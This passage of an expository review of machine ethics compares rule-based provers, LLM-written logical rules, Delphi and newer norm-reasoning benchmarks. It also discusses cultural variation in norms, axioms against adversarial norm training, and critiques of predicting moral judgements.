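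Most people would probably accept that priority, but it came from a language model that had been given the conclusion it had to reach. Farjami and colleagues don't report giving the models the same premises with the opposite conclusion. If GPT-4o could also have written a priority for leaving the patient untreated, Isabelle might have verified that explanation as well.

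## Can a language model write the rules, or replace them?

Chanin and Hunter's converter makes the same changes to every graph, whatever the sentence means, so it turns "It's rude not to thank someone" into a rule that classes eating breakfast as rude. A language model can take the meaning into account, so it might write a better rule, one that applies to a person who received help and thanked nobody. It could also supply the background knowledge that a proof needs, or judge the situation directly, without rules.

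### A model and a prover take turns

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, combined a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with NLProlog, the soft-unification prover that Weber and colleagues built. The model explains why an act is wrong, and the prover checks the explanation. The researchers supplied rules about six moral foundations, such as care and authority. One rule is that physically harming an animal violates the norm of care:

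`violate_care_physical(X, Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y)`

This is written in Prolog, where `:-` means "if" and the conclusion comes first. For the statement "I crushed the frog", the system works like this:

1. A separate program labels the crushing as the action, the speaker as the doer and the frog as the thing affected.
2. GPT-3.5 drafts a few sentences about what is wrong with the act, and names the norm it violates.
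3. GPT-3.5 translates its sentences into Prolog, for example `compression(X) :- crush(X)` and `animal(X) :- frog(X)`.
4. NLProlog tries to prove each possible violation. If its best proof ends in the violation that GPT-3.5 named, the explanation counts as valid.
5. If the explanation isn't valid, or the proof didn't need all of it, the system keeps only the sentences that the proof used. It asks GPT-3.5 for the missing premises and a new guess at the violation, and goes back to step 3.

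For "I left from the prison without checking out", the first draft stated that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. NLProlog found no proof because nothing in the draft connected leaving to disobedience. In the next round, GPT-3.5 added that connection along with several irrelevant sentences, most of which the system removed one round later.

The researchers tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without a prover. The table also gives F1 scores for naming the right violation, with answers from human annotators as the standard:

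| | Chain of thought | First draft | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, easy | 22.9% | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Valid explanations, hard | 10.3% | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| F1 for the violation, easy | 54.5 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| F1 for the violation, hard | 54.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 |

Revision made many more explanations valid but hardly improved the answers. On the hard statements, validity rose by over 23 percentage points and F1 by 0.3 points. People scored about 84 on the same task. Validity can rise without better answers because an explanation counts as valid if GPT-3.5 and NLProlog identify the same violation, even if it is the wrong one.

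Most of the remaining invalid explanations were missing a premise. Human reviewers judged that about 82% of a sample could have been repaired by adding a plausible one. Giving GPT-3.5 the correct violation also made proofs easier to find. Quan and colleagues found that 247 of the 311 explanations (79%) passed within four rounds with this information, compared with about 60% after three revisions without it.

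### Translating a legal code

Legal texts are a good test of translation because experts have already written some of them as logic. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used part of an Australian code on how telecommunications companies must handle complaints. Their target language combines default rules with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Here is one rule:

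`complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)`

The formula means that if there is a complaint and the consumer consents, the company may close the complaint. `[P]` stands for permission, `[O]` for obligation and `[F]` for prohibition, and the double arrow marks a default rule. Priorities settle conflicts between such rules, as in Horty's theory.

The researchers tested three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3) and five reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-R1). DeepSeek-R1 first split the code into short passages, and the test used 22 of them. In the main prompt, the researchers gave each model three worked examples and told it to choose its predicates, work out the if-then structure, identify the obligations and permissions, and then write the rules.

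Horner and colleagues judged the results with six questions:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
2. Is each rule well formed?
3. Does it mean what the text means?
4. Are obligation, permission, prohibition and "not" in the right places?
5. Does it have the right conditions?
6. Are its predicate names clear, and the same as in other rules where they should be?

A rule that failed one of questions 2 to 5 automatically failed the later ones, and an incomplete translation halved the score for the whole passage.

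They also compared the models' rules with 52 rules that experts had written, counting a full match only if both the conditions and the conclusion meant the same. The best overall result came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. Ordinary GPT-4o, when given all the passages at once, was slightly more precise, with 29 matches out of 36, but it found only 56% of the experts' rules.

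In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Other mistakes kept recurring:

- **Missing rules.** The code forbids closing a complaint unless the consumer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included the permissions but left out the prohibition.
- **"And" instead of "or".** Some rules required several conditions together when the text required only one of them.
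- **Wrong conditions.** Rules had too many conditions, too few, or irrelevant ones.
- **Broken cross-references.** A model would write a condition for "has complied with clause (c)", but the rules it wrote for clause (c) never made that condition true. The permission could therefore never apply.
- **Changing names.** Where the experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`, models wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one passage and `resolvedBy15Days` in another. To an ordinary prover, these are unrelated.

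Soft unification could connect the different names, but `cannotResolveIn15Days`, another of the models' variants, would probably look similar too. When the researchers gave the models a list of the names they had already used, the models reused more names, but often where they didn't belong.

The experiment also left out priorities between rules, because the passages rarely needed them. The clause about closing complaints does need one. If a consumer consents, the general prohibition and the permission both apply, and neither overrides the other without a priority. The results therefore don't show whether a model can rank norms.

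The experts' rules are an imperfect standard too. The code entitles a consumer who asks for urgent treatment to an explanation of how the company prioritises complaints. The experts left this out, so some models lost marks for including it. Horner and colleagues also cite a study in which three experienced coders separately translated the same parts of Australian copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, and between 26% and 53% did after the coders had agreed on a vocabulary. A model that matches 69% of one set of expert rules may therefore be doing about as well as another expert would.

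### Valid proofs from wrong rules

A prover checks whether a verdict follows from the formulas, but it can't check whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. Take the made-up rule "It's rude to phone people before 8am or after 10pm". A model that confuses "or" with "and" would write:

`phone(E) ∧ before-8am(E) ∧ after-10pm(E) → BAD(E)`

This formula is well formed and contradicts nothing, but no call can meet its condition. If someone phones at 6am, the prover correctly reports that no verdict follows. A model that dropped the times would write `phone(E) → BAD(E)`, and the prover could then validly prove that it's wrong to phone someone at noon.

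The frog example contains a similar mistake. GPT-3.5 wrote that crushing is a kind of compression and that compression is a pushing force. NLProlog then matched "pushing force" with "physical harm" because their similarity score, 0.823, was above the threshold of 0.5. The verdict on the frog is right, but the proof treats any pushing force as harm. If GPT-3.5 added that bandaging is a kind of compression, the same rules would prove that a vet who bandages a dog's leg has violated the norm of care. The experiment could not reveal this problem because all 311 statements described acts that people already considered wrong.

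Revising until a proof succeeds doesn't help, and may make things worse. The prover can detect a missing premise, but it accepts any premise that completes the proof, true or false. The same weakness affected the case of the feverish patient, where GPT-4o added the priority that made the required conclusion follow.

People can catch some of these mistakes by testing each rule on situations with known verdicts. A call at 6am would expose the "and", and a call at noon would expose the missing times. As in software testing, somebody has to think of the right cases. Someone could also compare each formula with its sentence, but that requires understanding logic and takes much more time than vetting the English sentences alone.

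### Delphi, a model that judges directly

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that uses no formulas. They trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of which come from Social Chemistry 101. The researchers reached this number by using templates to combine actions with situations and turn statements into questions. They also reversed the judgements in some rules. For example, they changed "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "It is rude to protect the feelings of others" and taught Delphi to disagree with the new statement.

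Delphi classifies a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short comment such as "it's rude". On examples from Norm Bank that it hadn't seen in training, it agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 agreed 79.5% of the time, and GPT-3 60.2%, or 82.8% with some examples in its prompt.

Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because its training examples came from the same datasets and templates as the test. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,700 judgements, so the underlying model had probably learned a lot about everyday norms before training on Norm Bank. The scores for the GPT models are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

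Delphi handles context much better than simple rules do. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. A monotonic logic can't shift its judgement like this when details are added. In 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding details to a simple act, Delphi's judgement always shifted in the same direction as people's. When the researchers also counted the size of the shift, Delphi matched people 74.5% of the time.

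However, Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make, particularly on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Its answers about other cultures varied in accuracy. It correctly rated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly rated eating with the left hand as normal in India.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of them. It made no mistakes about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation, but 6.07% of its answers about groups defined by wealth or class were wrong.

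Some of these mistakes may come from ambiguous wording. A person who denies that North Koreans "have the right" to something might be describing North Korea's government rather than approving of it. Changing the wording to "should have the right" reduced the error rate to 0.2%, but Delphi still gave wrong answers about some groups, including homeless people.

To reduce the bias, the researchers had at least three people check each of Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions that the public had asked it online. Retraining Delphi on about 200,000 corrected examples cut its error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. Removing about half of the errors this way took much more work than deleting an offensive rule would.

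### Adding rules to Delphi

The researchers also built DelphiHYBRID, which combines many separate judgements about a situation instead of relying on one. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. **Rephrase and divide the situation.** GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". A parser splits the situation into a main event, "shooting a bear", and a secondary one, "save your child".
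2. **Collect judgements.** Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Separately, a model called COMET lists likely causes and effects of the event, and the program searches them for morally important words. Hand-written rules turn these into further judgements. The rules follow ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
3. **Mark the conflicts.** The program draws a graph in which each judgement is a node, and connects any two that are logically inconsistent. For example, a sentence and its paraphrase should have the same verdict.
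4. **Choose which judgements to keep.** A solver looks for the best compromise between keeping judgements and avoiding conflicts. The remaining judgements then decide the verdict by majority vote.

The fourth step is a MAX-SAT problem, which means finding a solution that satisfies as many conditions as possible when it may be impossible to satisfy them all. For each judgement i, let `x_i` be 1 if the program keeps it and 0 if not, and let `w_i` be its weight. For each conflicting pair, `x_ij` can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The solver maximises:

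`(sum of w_i × x_i) + (sum of x_ij)`, where `x_ij ≤ 2 − x_i − x_j`

Delphi's judgements of the original situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its judgements of the parts and the judgements from the hand-written rules have a weight of 1.

One of the researchers' examples is "mass genocide for greater good". Here is a simplified graph for it, with made-up judgements:

| Judgement | Source | Verdict | Weight |
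|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| First paraphrase | Delphi | Bad | 3 |
| Second paraphrase | Delphi | Bad | 3 |
| "Mass genocide" | Delphi | Bad | 1 |
| "Do not kill" | Rule | Bad | 1 |

Suppose the neutral judgement conflicts with each of the other four. Keeping all five judgements gives 11 points for their weights and none for resolved conflicts. Dropping the neutral one gives 8 points for the remaining weights and 4 for the resolved conflicts, or 12 in total. The program therefore drops it, and the verdict is "bad".

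The solver doesn't always remove every inconsistency. If the neutral judgement conflicted only with the two paraphrases, dropping it would lose 3 points and gain only 2, so the program would keep all five and leave the disagreement to the majority vote.

DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on a sample from Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, DelphiHYBRID would give fewer correct answers overall unless more than about 35% of questions were of the difficult kind. Using it could still be worthwhile, because excusing genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging table manners.

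The graph also shows which judgements led to the verdict. But many of those judgements, including the ones with the most weight, come from Delphi, and the graph doesn't explain why Delphi produced them. Someone who disagreed with the principle "do not kill" could edit it, but they would have to retrain Delphi to change its judgements about bears.

### Newer tests of language models

General language models now make many of the judgements that Delphi's designers had to train it to make. So researchers have begun to test the skills behind a good judgement, including reasoning about obligations, noticing what matters and learning unfamiliar norms.

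Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell which conclusions follow from statements about duty and permission. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, all from 2024. On 640 one-step problems, GPT-4o scored 84% without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern.

Most of the models had trouble inferring "you may do this" from "you must do this". But some of these "errors" look reasonable. GPT-4o answered that "You can choose to take care of your health" does not follow from "You must take care of your health", because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that the matter was optional, as many people would.

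A clearer weakness was that GPT-4o's logic depended on the content of the sentences. Without examples, it scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it. A theorem prover would treat both kinds the same, since it uses only the form of an argument.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models notice which details of a story matter morally. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without doing the moral analysis themselves. With 12 stories from published research, the models did as well as ordinary people or better on every measure. The researchers then used 12 new stories that mixed important details with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than ordinary people at picking out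 what mattered. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1 and professional philosophers did about as well as ordinary people.

The gap was moderate. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people would prefer the answer from Claude, the weakest model at this task, about 41% of the time. The comparison also slightly favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. All six models are well behind those of late 2026, so the more lasting result is that a test can be too easy if its author has already removed the irrelevant details. "Hanging up on my cousin" is an extreme example. Its writer had already decided that the hanging up mattered and left out details such as the weather and the make of the phone. Neither Chanin and Hunter's program nor Delphi has to make that selection when given such a short text.

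Two other tests used more recent models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn norms that they couldn't already know. Each model was placed in a simulated café, shop or similar setting where everyone followed an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queueing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. A red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

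Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The tasks were easy, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals if we ignore violations. People reached 88.0%, but this figure uses the best human performance on each norm, so an average person would presumably have done worse.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes and very little from watching others. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep away from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after being penalized itself. When the researchers told it the real rule, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. Discovering the norm was much harder for this model than following it, which is a good argument for writing norms down even if a language model will apply them.

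In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could suggest a sensible next action and give good reasons for it. Their benchmark has 1,420 short first-person video clips. A model proposes actions and links each one to reasons and visible facts, somewhat like the steps of a proof. The researchers score the actions, the facts and the links between them against a reference answer. Each clip's overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so a model can't make up for poor reasons with a plausible action.

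GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models in the main comparison, with an average of 0.385. In one clip, a badminton player holds out the shuttlecock to someone nearby. Qwen3-VL-8B suggested serving it over the net, which suits badminton but not that moment. The reference answers can't list every sensible action, so a reasonable suggestion can score low. When three people each suggested an action for 30 of the clips, their actions scored only 0.257 for similarity to the reference. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They also measure the quality of a model's stated reasons, but not whether those reasons caused its choice.

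### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Coverage | Consistency | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, rules and prover | Only situations that match a rule | Same formulas and settings, same verdict | Every step of the proof | Edit a rule |
| Model-written rules and prover | Wider, because the model can add premises | The same text may get different formulas | Every step, but not why the model wrote a premise | Edit a rule, once someone finds the mistake |
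| Delphi | Almost any short situation | Paraphrases may get different verdicts | None | Collect new judgements and retrain |
| DelphiHYBRID | Almost any short situation | Removes some conflicts | The judgements behind the verdict | Edit the hand-written rules, or retrain Delphi |
| General language model | Almost any situation | Can depend on wording | Stated reasons, which may not be the real ones | Change the instructions, or retrain |

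Wide coverage helps only if the answers are good. When Chanin and Hunter's program has no suitable rule, it gives no verdict, so the user knows to look elsewhere. Delphi, by contrast, answers a strange question about genocide as readily as an ordinary one about giving a friend a lift.

Correcting a general language model can be as simple as adding a sentence to its instructions, which is easier than editing a formula, but the model may not follow that sentence. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule of its simulated community, it still failed about 9% of the tests. It completed almost all of the tasks, so the failures were nearly always due to breaking the rule. A prover always applies the rules it is given, including badly translated ones.

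A sensible compromise would be to have a language model translate each rule once, have people test the formula, and then store it. Storing the formula matters because a model may translate the same rule differently the next time. Horner and colleagues found that their models' output varied even with the settings meant to prevent this. Situations are harder, because each new one has to be translated when somebody asks for a verdict. If the model then drops a "not", as in the Christmas presents example, even a carefully checked set of rules can give the wrong verdict.

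## Does encoding what people approve of make a machine ethical?

Even if the parser made no mistakes and the rules had all the right exceptions and priorities, the program would only give the verdicts that the crowdworkers would give. Those verdicts could still be wrong, and better parsing or proof would not correct them.

### The missing premise

Suppose most annotators call hanging up on someone rude, and let `m` stand for this majority. A careful translation would be:

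`hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → calls-rude(m, H)`

Chanin and Hunter's converter produces this instead:

`hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)`

The annotators have dropped out. The first formula is about what certain people say, and a survey could check it. The second is about whether hanging up is bad. To get from the first to the second, the program needs another premise:

`calls-rude(m, X) → BAD(X)`

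The verdict `BAD(h)` follows only with the premise that whatever most annotators call rude is bad. Without this premise, `calls-rude(m, h)` can be true while `BAD(h)` is false. Collecting more judgements wouldn't help, because they would only add facts about what people say. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

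One could defend the converter by reading BAD as short for "bad according to the annotators". This shorthand is harmless as long as every rule comes from the same group and nobody treats the verdict as advice. But people will want to combine rules from different groups, and Chanin and Hunter suggest that such systems could give recommendations on social situations.

### Who the annotators were

Even `m` is an overstatement, because a single worker wrote each rule and the agreement ratings are guesses. Forbes and colleagues report that the workers were mostly white Americans and that 63% had no children, although the dataset includes rules about parenting, such as "You should be there for your child's birthday".

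A programmer who wanted the formulas to specify whose judgments they encode would have trouble finding out who the annotators were. The public dataset leaves out their demographic details, which *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to get from the dataset's creators.

How much this matters depends on how much norms differ between societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and eating, were in 10 situations, such as a funeral or a job interview. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People almost everywhere disapprove of much the same things, so an American rule about laughing at funerals should work fairly well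 in other societies.

Where societies differed, those that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

The survey probably understates the variation, though. The researchers chose ordinary behaviours that people could rate in most places, and they had to leave out kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. They also relied on convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half the participants were students.

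Norms also change over time. In 22 societies with comparable data from about twenty years earlier, crying had become more acceptable in all of them, while flirting had become more acceptable in only four. The changes were small, but a rule would still need to specify when it applies as well as where.

### Rules from two places

Leaving a little food on your plate in an Egyptian home shows appreciation for your host, according to a norm that *Cultural Compass* (2026) quotes from *NormAd* (2024), a dataset of etiquette from 75 countries. Many British parents teach their children that leaving food is rude. An act that shows appreciation isn't rude, so as universal rules the two norms become:

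- Egypt: `leave-food(E) → ¬BAD(E)`
- Britain: `leave-food(E) → BAD(E)`

These rules are consistent only if nobody leaves food. Once a guest does, `leave-food(n)` leads to both `BAD(n)` and `¬BAD(n)`, a contradiction.

Tagging each verdict with a group solves this:

- `leave-food(E) → ¬BAD(E, egypt)`
- `leave-food(E) → BAD(E, britain)`

If each verdict is tagged with a culture, the program can prove that the same act is fine by Egyptian standards and rude by British ones. But when a British guest has dinner with an Egyptian family in London, the guest can't work out from those two verdicts whether to finish the rice.

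A programmer could put the location in the condition instead, so that the Egyptian rule applies only in Egypt. This always gives priority to local custom, so it is less neutral than it looks. The guest in London would clear the plate and might disappoint the hosts. A rule to follow the hosts' customs would work better here, but it would be terrible in a house where the custom is to hit the children.

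Olson and colleagues' system, which stores Karli's instructions about her medical records, shows where tags work well. It keeps each person's norms in a separate part of its knowledge base. Before carrying out a plan, it checks the relevant person's norms and drops the plan unless it can prove that this person permits it. Karli is obviously the relevant person for her own records, but at a dinner both the host and the guest have some claim to be the relevant person.

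### Filling in the tags

Someone also has to find out what each group thinks. *NormAd* takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organisations produce largely to educate the Australian public, so the tag `egypt` roughly means "as described in an Australian reference work on Egypt".

Asking a language model would be cheaper than surveying people. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), three of the researchers behind the 90-society survey, asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings. They used GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

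On average, the models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about what they find vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models detected the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic.

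When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. But those answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so they resembled the models' version of American norms rather than the norms Americans reported.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found a similar default in GPT-4o. They also asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to write rules of thumb about films from their own countries. Other people from those countries rated the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones, but more generic.

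When Liu and colleagues asked the model to rate rules as a person from a particular country, its answers showed stereotypes. Chinese annotators moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but the model, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are discouraged from living alone, but the Iranian annotators were divided. A single tag for Iran would hide that division even if it recorded the majority view correctly. Most of the annotators also lived in English-speaking countries, so opinion within Iran may differ from theirs.

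### Teaching a machine bad norms

Local custom seems like a good guide to what to do with leftovers, but not to whether to hit children. Developmental psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel described this as the difference between convention and morality. Conventions depend on what a group has settled on, while moral norms are supposed to hold whatever the group thinks.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a system which learns all its norms from other people can't distinguish what people approve of from what is right. It learns decent norms only if it happens to have decent teachers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, called feminism a "cancer" within 15 hours, and Microsoft took it down the same day. In Olson's view, a machine should treat such messages as evidence of what some population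 thinks should be done, but not necessarily of what should be done.

Olson and Forbus (2023) built a system on this principle in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. "Adversarial norm training" means deliberately teaching a system bad norms. Their system learns from testimony by filling in norm frames. It combines conflicting testimony into a lower and an upper estimate of how well the evidence supports each evaluation, and it adopts the evaluation as a belief when the midpoint reaches 0.9. For example, if the estimates for "smoking indoors is impermissible" were 0.86 and 0.98, the midpoint would be 0.92 and the system would believe it.

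The researchers then added five moral axioms that no testimony can change. Four are prohibitions: don't harm an agent, don't hinder anyone's freedom, don't hinder access to resources, and don't be unfair. The fifth is an obligation to help others. Anything the system can derive from the axioms counts as knowledge, and knowledge always overrides belief. Here is how it evaluates kicking a dog:

1. It imagines a case in which somebody kicks a dog.
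2. Its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
3. So the person in the imagined case is harming an agent.
4. An axiom forbids harming an agent, and if something is forbidden, so is every specific way of doing it.
5. Therefore kicking a dog is impermissible.

Once the system has proved that kicking dogs is wrong, it will keep that verdict however many people tell it otherwise. It normally finds no such proof for questions like whether to slurp soup from the bowl, so it goes along with what people have told it.

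To test the system, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies and reversed every judgement. In this "Inverted World", hitting people, talking back to your teacher and eating with your fingers are all obligatory. The psychologists had asked people whether an act would become acceptable if an authority approved of it, and the Inverted World puts a similar question to a machine. The researchers trained one version of the system with the axioms and one without, then tested both on the 109 distinct cases. For conventions, the right answer was to adopt the inverted rule:

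| Type of norm | Cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, based on an obligation | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Convention | 75 | 75 | 74 |

Without axioms, the system accepted stealing and killing because everyone in the Inverted World did. Adding axioms blocked every attempt to make it accept a forbidden act, and it still learned every convention except talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

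The system did badly on obligations because they don't extend to specific acts the way prohibitions do. A prohibition on harm covers every way of harming someone, but an obligation to help doesn't require every way of helping. You could fulfil it by giving directions to a stranger and still refuse to share your lunch. The system therefore couldn't prove that sharing is required or reject the lesson that you shouldn't help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest more specific axioms, such as "donate once a year".

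The perfect score on prohibitions is less impressive than it looks. When the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, the researchers relabelled it to agree with their axioms. They also added concepts to the knowledge base by hand where the axioms needed them. Finally, they reversed only the judgements and left the facts unchanged. If someone had taught the system that kicking doesn't harm dogs, the proof would have failed at the second step.

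### Who justifies the axioms?

In the 2022 paper, Olson raises the objection that the axioms also come from people. Calling them axioms may just give the programmers' opinions a higher status than everyone else's. Olson has only a partial answer: very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of a particular society.

Far more people would agree that harming others is wrong than would agree about leftovers. But abstract axioms mostly move the disagreement into the background knowledge. Olson and Forbus want their system to reject a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife, though they would accept it as a convention. Yet a Brahman who believes this already accepts the axiom against harm, and disagrees with the researchers about what happens to souls. If a Brahman programmer added that belief to the knowledge base as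 a fact, the system would prove that eating the chicken is impermissible by the same steps as for the dog, and no testimony that it is acceptable could change the verdict.

If dogs are agents, chickens probably are too, and slaughtering a chicken surely harms it. The system would then forbid most meat production. Some philosophers would welcome that conclusion, but it would follow from a classification that somebody may have made without thinking about ethics.

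The axioms can also conflict with ordinary duties. A surgeon who must operate has to cut the patient, so the system can infer that causing harm is obligatory, which contradicts the axiom against it. Olson and Forbus argue that such contradictions are useful because they reveal moral dilemmas. But few people think removing an appendix is a dilemma, and the surgeon still needs to know whether to operate. They suggest comparing degrees of harm, which would require the kind of priorities that Ross thought no algorithm could supply.

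A program that leaves out the axioms still needs justification. If it infers BAD directly from what annotators say, it relies on `calls-rude(m, X) → BAD(X)`, which is also an axiom and much harder to defend than "don't harm others". Olson and Forbus at least state their axioms, so people can argue about them.

### The case against predicting moral judgements

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole project of training models to make moral judgements about short texts. Their main example is Delphi.

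Part of their criticism is about the data. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk if you're allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It returned "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, although one is a religious rule and the other is medical advice. Chanin and Hunter's BAD merges different kinds of judgement in the same way.

Talat and colleagues' more fundamental argument is that averaging moral views doesn't work like averaging a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight. The average guess can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. In parts of Europe, though, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and asking more of them wouldn't bring the average any closer to the truth. Majorities have also accepted slavery. Those views changed because people argued against them, and when a model repeats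 the majority view, people who disagree have nobody to argue with.

Someone who believes in moral truth can still accept this argument. It requires only that people's moral errors often lean in the same direction, as they do with prejudice.

Talat and colleagues also ask who is accountable. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but Delphi combines many workers' judgements into new ones that none of them made. Chanin and Hunter's program handles this better, because a critic can trace a verdict to one sentence and delete that sentence. But the program doesn't average workers' judgements, so one worker's rule can decide a case whether or not anyone else agrees.

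### "It only describes"

Delphi's designers could reply that they presented it as a model of descriptive ethics. On this view, "it's rude" is a prediction of what the crowdworkers would say, not an endorsement of their opinion. The online demonstration also carried a warning not to use its answers as advice for humans.

Talat and colleagues respond that giving a moral judgement is prescriptive in any context, because it ranks some actions above others. That seems too strong. A sociologist could use Delphi to estimate how American crowdworkers would judge 1,000 situations and publish the results as estimates without endorsing any of them. The question would then be whether the estimates were accurate, which surveys could settle. But Talat and colleagues are right that Delphi's designers didn't stick to this use. They described its training data as a moral textbook for machines, which suggests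 they wanted to teach machines morality, not just estimate people's opinions.

The reply is weaker when somebody asks the program for advice. If a user asks about hanging up on a cousin and the program answers "BAD", the user isn't told that this is a prediction of crowdworkers' judgments. Answering "most of our annotators would call this rude" would at least be honest.

Even a purely descriptive statistic about what people approve of can influence moral judgement. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, without any arguments. In this group, people changed sides or became less confident in 15.9% of judgements, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Among those who weren't already at maximum confidence, 25.9%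 became more confident, compared with 8.6% of the control group. These results don't prove that the figures did any harm, because it can be sensible to change your mind when many people disagree with you.

The reply fails completely when a program acts on its own verdicts. Suppose most residents of a town would refuse to rent to Roma families, and a letting agency there uses a program that predicts which tenants the residents would approve of and rejects the rest. Each prediction may accurately describe the residents' views, but the program still discriminates. By acting on the predictions, the agency assumes that whatever the majority disapproves of should not happen, even if nobody wrote that assumption down.

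More accurate predictions would make this program worse, because it would miss fewer Roma applicants. This illustrates why Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

Acting on a record of what people want can be acceptable. Olson and colleagues' system does this when it refuses to share Karli's prescriptions with her mother. Most people would defend the premise "do what Karli permits with Karli's records", but not "house only the people the neighbours like".

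Talat and colleagues prefer safeguards that don't require the machine to reason morally, just as a seat belt protects a passenger without moral reasoning. The agency could forbid its program to use ethnic origin or anything that stands in for it, and have staff check whom it rejects. People would still have to choose and defend that rule, but a rejected family would know whom to challenge.
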